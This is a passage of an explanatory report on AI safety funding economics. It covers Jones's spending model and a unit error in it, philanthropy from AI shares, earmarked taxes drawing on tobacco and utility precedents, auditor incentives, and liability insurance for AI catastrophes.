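Because no amount of money is sure to remove the risk, spending in Jones's model only lowers it. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. AI arrives whatever she does, and about ten years later there is a single chance of a disaster that kills everyone. In the main version, she cares only about her own life, not future generations.

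She should keep paying until the last dollar of consumption she gives up is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it buys:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the value to her of a little more consumption, c. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the risk falls when she spends a little more than x on safety, and βV is the value of the life she would have afterwards, discounted because it lies in the future. If s is the share of her income that goes on safety, the condition becomes

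s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the rest of her life in years of consumption. With a life worth $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, v is about 180. Jones sets δ at 1% and η at a deliberately low 0.01. The product ηδv is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

To get more exact results, he has to assume how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

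Because nobody knows these numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. In the main version, the initial risk ranged from zero to 2%.

| Version | Average best spending, % of GDP | Best spending is zero | Best spending is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% of cases | 65.1% of cases |
| Some value on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
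| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For instance, if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount in the model would be zero. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is probably at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### A problem with the percentages

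These results look too high on the model's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of output, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats a whole decade's income as one unit when calculating the cost. This makes the benefits look ten times too large. With consistent units, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulations would also give zero, rather than just a third of them.

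The simpler formula is more defensible. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or a total of about $1,000 a person, which is $100 a year for ten years. For the whole United States, that comes to about $34 billion a year. This is a ninth of the amount Jones suggested to Gilson, but more than 20 times the generous count of worldwide safety spending.

Both calculations depend almost entirely on how much the spending reduces risk. The $34 billion figure assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, which nobody has measured. Jones's baseline curve also gives a rather low estimate of what the first few billion dollars would achieve, since it assumes that spending a full year of US output would remove only half of the removable risk. If the cheapest precautions are much more effective than that, some spending is clearly worthwhile even when a huge programme is not.

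A break-even calculation avoids guessing the whole curve. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. Spending another $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers a 1% risk by at least about one part in 34,000. That seems a small reduction, but a badly chosen project could fail to achieve it or even raise the risk.

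### Other objections to these models

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculated that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an extinction risk of around 1%, and they called the shortage of safety research "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payments are certain to remove the risk. The result is therefore the most that society should pay for perfect safety, and it doesn't show how much to spend on research that may fail.

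*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) instead objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It argues that economists should first ask what such a system would gain from harming or helping people. If it would often gain by helping them, the risk is lower than Jones assumes. However, Jones's 1% also includes the risk that people might use AI to make a deadly virus.

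Some people who work on AI risk fear that a sudden, large increase in funding would do more harm than good. Many of them already believe that some of their colleagues' projects increase the danger, for example by helping developers build more capable models. Jones's model excludes this possibility by assuming that safety spending either reduces the risk or has no effect.

### Why safety spending should not match commercial spending

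Matching commercial AI spending dollar for dollar would be a poor goal for safety spending. Airbags, for example, have saved thousands of lives for a small fraction of the price of a car. If chip prices doubled, a rule of equal spending would raise the safety budget even though the danger had not changed.

A share of research spending makes a better target than a share of all spending. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other well-known AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But a third is still a round number, and it leaves open which projects deserve the money. The target would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety.

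In Gan's model, a developer that gives more computing to safety research must take it either from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers doesn't change the development schedule, while taking it from capability research delays new models and gives safety researchers more time. Which source leaves customers better off depends mostly on how quickly they could use the computing freed up when development ends.

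In Gan's main scenario, AI research speeds up rapidly over 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power away from customers and using more of it for safety early on lowers the chance to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%. Gan bases these numbers on judgments about risk and does not present them as estimates of the real probability. The reason for starting early applies beyond these numbers, because a safety method can reduce only the dangers still ahead when researchers discover it.

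### How fast the field can use more money

Starting early is difficult because the field is small. If donors offered $10 billion next year to the planeload of people in Parmy Olson's estimate, each would get over $30 million. Much of the money would go to higher salaries or weaker projects until new people had learned the work. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses whether there are enough talented people to absorb the money in AI philanthropy in general.

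A research group can spend money faster on computing power than on hiring, since it can rent more chips within weeks. But chips are less useful to researchers who can't examine the most advanced models, and developers decide who can examine them.

Lack of money still seems to hold back some good work. When OpenAI explained its gift to the Alignment Project, it mentioned a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. Berger wrote in March that Coefficient was seeing more and more good opportunities across its causes, partly because of its earlier spending on new fields. Redwood could use a $36 million grant because earlier grants had helped it build a staff and a track record. The field can probably absorb a few times its present budget within a couple of years, but not the hundreds of billions in Jones's higher estimates.

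### Safety money that depends on AI shares

Much more money may soon arrive, mostly from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spend 10% of this a year, they would spend about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Fortune (2026) cites a lower Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years.

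The $40 billion is a projection for all causes, including AI safety. It assumes that the listings go ahead, share prices hold up and donors give unusually quickly. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that these donors will behave like earlier rich donors, with payout rates nearer the minimum. At 5% a year instead of 10%, the sum falls to about $18 billion. Campaigners for other causes are also seeking the money, and Fortune describes dinners at AI companies where opponents of factory farming tried to win over the staff. If AI safety received a twentieth of the $18 billion, it would get about $900 million a year, a large increase for the field but less than 0.25% of the four companies' capital spending in 2025.

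The value of these shares can change quickly. Late in 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. A stake of about 26% would be worth $39 billion less at the lower valuation, a difference of more than 900 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025.

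Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. One advantage is that safety funding grows with the industry. But the funding could disappear in a crash, while models already released would still be in use. A strict safety law could also reduce funding if it lowered AI share prices, because the donors who had helped to pass it would have less money to give.

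Donors can affect researchers' independence without interfering in their work. A researcher who hopes for a grant from Anthropic's early employees may hesitate to recommend that Anthropic stop training its next model, even if those donors would not object. The cigarette companies went much further, and their lawyers directed some of the research that the industry paid for. There is no sign of anything like that at Coefficient or Redwood.

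However, Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Redwood's main known funder therefore had ties to OpenAI's closest rival when Redwood examined the failure at OpenAI. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry than others. He also describes Anthropic's donors as just a bunch of individuals. Many separate donors would have more trouble steering research than a single company would.

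Funders whose money comes from elsewhere give much less. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), whose money came from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, announced a five-year, $100 million programme in July to make AI, biotechnology and quantum computing safer. That averages $20 million a year for all three fields, a little over half of what Coefficient gave Redwood in one grant.

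## Ways to fund the side that has no industry behind it

AI safety funding that comes from AI shares can disappear when the shares fall or the donors change their minds. Governments have sometimes funded interests that no industry defends by taxing a harmful product, sending settlement money to a foundation, adding a charge to electricity bills or matching an industry's contributions. Compulsory payment prevents free riding, but whoever controls the money can still cut it or spend it on something else.

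### California's tobacco tax

In 1988 California voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside 5 cents of that for a campaign against smoking. Smokers therefore funded the campaign, and the governor and legislature controlled the spending within rules the voters had set.

Fichtenberg and Glantz (2000), in *Association of the California Tobacco Control Program with Declines in Cigarette Consumption*, compared California with the rest of the United States before and after the state's tobacco control programme began. They studied heart disease because a smoker's risk of a heart attack falls by half within a year of quitting, while lung cancer takes much longer to respond. Between 1989 and 1997, about 33,300 fewer Californians died of heart disease than if the state's earlier trend relative to the rest of the country had continued. California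 Healthline's *Antismoking Campaign Effective at Cutting Heart Disease, Study Says* put the cost of the campaign at $1 billion, or about $30,000 for each death avoided. That is about 0.3% of the $10 million at which US agencies value a life.

The state cut the programme back from 1992. Cigarette consumption then fell more slowly, by about two packets less per person each year, and Fichtenberg and Glantz linked the cuts to 8,300 additional deaths. This slowdown is better evidence that the campaign worked than the original improvement, which the higher price of cigarettes could partly explain. The tax stayed in place after 1992, so the main change was to the campaign. But the study covers a single state, and the tobacco companies may also have changed their marketing there.

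Much of the education money had gone to medical care for people on low incomes, a use that doctors' groups supported. Health charities sued several times to get it back. Glantz told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the governor at the time was closely allied with Philip Morris "and as a result, people died". State health officials defended the campaign's record. Glantz was not a neutral observer, having taken part in many of these fights, and the same tax helped pay for the research behind *Tobacco War*, Glantz's book about them.

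Diverting the money to medical care was easier to defend because medical care was a worthy use of it. Doctors and hospitals could also lobby for their share, unlike the teenagers who might have been persuaded not to smoke. Concentrated interests can still compete for the revenue from a tax earmarked for a diffuse interest.

### The "truth" campaign

The foundation behind the "truth" campaign received its money directly from the cigarette companies under the 1998 settlement, so state legislatures could not divert it. State officials and people they chose sat on its board. Its advertisements, which began in 2000, told teenagers about the companies' deception instead of lecturing them about their health.

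Farrelly and colleagues (2005), in the *American Journal of Public Health*, estimated the campaign's effect by comparing parts of the country where the advertisements ran more and less often. Smoking among American secondary-school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002. The campaign accounted for about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, which meant roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. Exposure to the advertisements wasn't randomized, so the areas may have differed in other ways, but the researchers controlled for cigarette prices and several other influences.

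The companies could not redirect the money as a legislature might have, but they had negotiated a condition under which the main payments could end after the first five years. The payments would continue only if the companies that had signed the settlement still held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Smaller companies had taken more than the remaining 0.95%, so the payments stopped. The settlement also forbade the foundation to "vilify" tobacco companies. Lorillard accused it of doing so, and the foundation had to defend its advertisements in court until it won in 2006.

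### Advocates for electricity customers

An American electricity company with a local monopoly needs a state commission's permission to raise its prices. Suppose it asks for another $100 million a year from five million customers. Each would pay an extra $20 a year, too little to justify hiring an economist to challenge the company's figures.

Most states therefore have a consumer advocate, a public office whose lawyers and economists argue the customers' case. Customers usually pay for it through their bills. In this example, an office with a $5 million budget would cost each of them $1 a year. A governor or attorney general often appoints its head, so a politician friendly to the company can weaken it.

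*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) compared price reviews with and without a consumer advocate. Commissions tended to allow utilities lower returns where there was an advocate. Part of the difference may arise because states that create advocates also appoint commissioners who are tougher on utilities.

California also pays private groups, known as intervenors, that take part in these cases. If the commission decides that a group made a substantial contribution, the electricity company must reimburse the group's reasonable costs and can then recover the money from customers. This rewards useful arguments, but it also gives the group a reason not to annoy the commission. California had earlier tried a cheaper approach by ordering a utility to include a consumer group's appeals in its billing envelopes,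 but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this violated the company's freedom of speech.

An AI safety advocate would find this job harder in the United States, because no federal agency holds hearings on whether a company may release a model. The advocate would also lack a goal as clear as a lower bill.

### Research that both sides pay for

Regulators and companies often disagree about the facts before they disagree about a rule. The EPA and American carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute more than 45 years ago to study the harm from vehicle exhaust. It typically receives balanced funding from the agency and the worldwide motor industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. One committee oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results. All the members of both committees listed in the *HEI Annual Report 2025* worked at universities.

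The institute's best-known project began after the EPA set limits on fine particles in 1997. The two large studies behind the limits had linked these particles to earlier deaths, but industry groups and some legislators doubted the findings. The institute reanalysed the data while protecting participants' privacy, and in 2000 it confirmed the findings. Carmakers could not easily dismiss the reanalysis as the work of activists, because they had funded the institute for two decades.

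However, the reanalysis appeared three years after the limits, and an institute that only reports evidence cannot make anyone act on it. Either side can also withdraw its funding. The EPA has agreed to contribute to the institute's 2025–2030 plan, but a future administration that wants weaker rules may see little reason to keep paying for evidence against them.

The UK's Alignment Project likewise combines government and developer money, but OpenAI's gift to it was voluntary and made up far less than half the total. An AI equivalent of the Health Effects Institute would need developers to commit firmly to sharing the cost and to provide access to their models.

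### Taxing AI to pay for safety

Jones, the economist who estimated how much to spend on AI safety, suggested to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, could fund the research. Four technology companies spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. If half of that went on GPUs, a 1% tax would have raised about $2 billion, more than the previous section's generous count of all spending on AI safety. There are few large sellers of these chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect.

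The tax would apply to every use of the chips, including medical and AI safety research. At 1% it would probably delay few projects, but a much higher rate could push data centres to other countries. The agency that received the money would also get more of it when chip sales rose.

Politicians who proposed taxes on AI in 2026 mostly planned to spend the money on things other than safety research. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, to support people who lose their jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares. Seven commissioners would run the resulting fund and spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments to the public and services such as health care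 and housing, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. The commissioners would have to promote public safety, among other goals, but the summary does not mention safety research when it describes the fund's payments.

The policy analyst Tad DeHaven objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Sanders's fund would give voters the same conflict of interest, because their yearly payments would shrink if a strict safety law lowered AI share prices.

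An opinion article in The Asset proposes several uses for AI taxes, including safety research, power-grid upgrades, worker training and education technology. Most of these have companies or unions to lobby for them. California's experience suggests that safety research would do badly against the others unless the law fixed its share, and perhaps even then.

A tax credit would avoid the fight over revenue by rewarding developers for doing the research themselves. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) summarises a law article that supports using tax policy this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes one such credit. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), a developer would get back 25% of its spending on AI security research if it spent more than the year before and published its findings.

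The cost of a tax credit depends on what it covers. If a developer raises its research spending from $100 million to $120 million and gets back a quarter of the total, taxpayers give up $30 million for at most $20 million of additional research. If the credit covers only the increase, they give up $5 million. In either case, the developer chooses the research and decides what counts as security.

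### Who should pay the auditor?

Governments can also employ their own evaluators, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund the institute and ministers control its budget, so its funding does not depend on pleasing developers. It still relies on their cooperation, because no British law requires developers to let it test their models.

Callander suggests that the United States create a dedicated AI agency early. He asks how finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had been created before the misconduct of the 2000s instead of after it. Once such an agency exists, its opponents need 60 senators to abolish it, but they can still cut its funding. Congress had tried to protect the bureau by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. The 2025 budget law, which needed only a simple majority, then cut the maximum it could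 draw by almost half.

The audits that Illinois requires and the White House accord promises raise a version of the same problem. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client to a less strict competitor, so every auditor has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund instead of having the factories pay them, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the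 limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the central fund mattered by itself.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the auditors. But checking whether an auditor missed a dangerous ability in an AI model is harder than repeating a pollution measurement. There are also few qualified auditors, and many have worked for developers or hope to.

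AI safety rules have lacked a group of businesses that profits from them, and a larger audit industry would provide one. That industry would also have reason to lobby for its own version of the rules. Audit firms earn more from frequent, lengthy audits than from a cheap test that makes most audits unnecessary, so their support for a requirement would not be good evidence that it reduces risk.

### How insurance could create an opposing stake

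State Farm went to court over airbags because it was already paying for crash injuries. If courts made AI developers pay for the harm their models cause, and insurers covered that liability, insurers would gain from safer models in the same way.

Suppose insurers cover a developer for $20 billion and put the chance of having to pay the full amount at 1% a year. Their expected loss is $200 million a year, so a safety rule that halved that chance would save them $100 million a year. In the contest model, insurers with that much at stake would win one time in 11 against developers with $1 billion to lose, whereas members of the public acting alone would almost never win.

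Insurance can also make developers less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, or refuse cover until they take certain precautions. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power stations, and bases its premiums partly on the results.

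Trout expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophic accidents that harm people outside the company. Developers already lose customers when a model makes frequent, visible errors, so insurers can add less in those cases. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, though he says it did not fund the research.

### What insurers cover in 2026

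Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, as the National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains. A narrower one keeps cover for physical harm. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Lucas (2026) reported in November that exclusions were also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

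Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but the insurer may choose not to. AIG, for example, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. A fire in one factory does not make a fire in another city more likely, so an insurer that covers thousands of factories can predict its yearly costs fairly well. But if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one fault can harm them all on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that leads to claims everywhere.

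Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that this dependence on a few models is the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They also found a small market in policies written specifically for AI:

| Insurer | Main emphasis of its AI cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than promised or decline over time |
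| Armilla | False answers and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

These descriptions come from public material, including advertising, so Leung and colleagues treat them as the most the policies might cover. The amounts are also small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Before offering cover, some insurers run simulations to see how often a model fails. These tests work as a kind of audit by a company that will lose money if it overlooks a problem.

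Insurance exclusions may also put pressure on AI developers. A business whose policy no longer covers AI has a reason to demand that the developer pay for any damage. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed making such promises to customers with no upper limit. These promises give Anthropic a stronger financial reason to prevent ordinary failures.

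Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries more that businesses without insurance will put off using AI. To speed up adoption, he proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market. More insurance could increase the total risk if it leads many more businesses to use AI and makes each use only slightly safer.

### Disasters too large to insure

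Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, even by combining policies. American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, and that has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. At $10 million a life, an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm, and insurance could not pay out at all after one that killed everyone.

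Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had not covered all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

Developers cannot make up the difference. Trout thought that a $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, but he was writing when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at about $300 billion. They could probably raise $20 billion now. A $1 trillion bill would still ruin them, especially since their shares would collapse after a disaster. Once damages exceed what a developer could pay, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

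Ordinary policies also exclude most of the likely causes of a catastrophe, such as acts of war, nuclear accidents and the failure of essential infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes a law that would require the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophic risks. These developers could not use insurers they own outright, because such an insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent.

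Some insurers told Trout they might provide a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford but a small developer could not. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so a strict requirement for more could stop AI development altogether. Trout proposes that developers form a joint insurer, under the threat that the insurance industry will be made to create one if the developers do not.

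A joint insurer could spread the cost of safety research that no developer would fund alone, but it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline. Under American negligence law, courts often judge a company by comparing it with others in its industry, so a single insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards equally low. Trout acknowledges this danger and prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

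Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past claims, because there have been none. Trout argues that insurers have often priced new dangers fairly well once they had thought of them. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers still paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. Insurers did much worse with terrorism before 2001 and with pandemics, which they had hardly considered.

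Insurers might also lobby to limit developers' liability, since that would reduce their own costs. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had influenced them. But companies that specialise in AI insurance, including Trout's employer, would benefit from a law that forced developers to buy it, whether or not the law made AI safer. Legislators might also treat the insurance as a reason not to create a public regulator.

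Some people in the industry want the government to cover losses above what private insurers can pay. If it did so for free, developers would keep the profits from dangerous models while taxpayers carried the risk. Trout has suggested that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk and spend the money on safety. This would work like the chip tax, except that a developer could pay less by becoming safer. An official would have to set the premium without any history of claims, and developers would have good reason to lobby for a low one.
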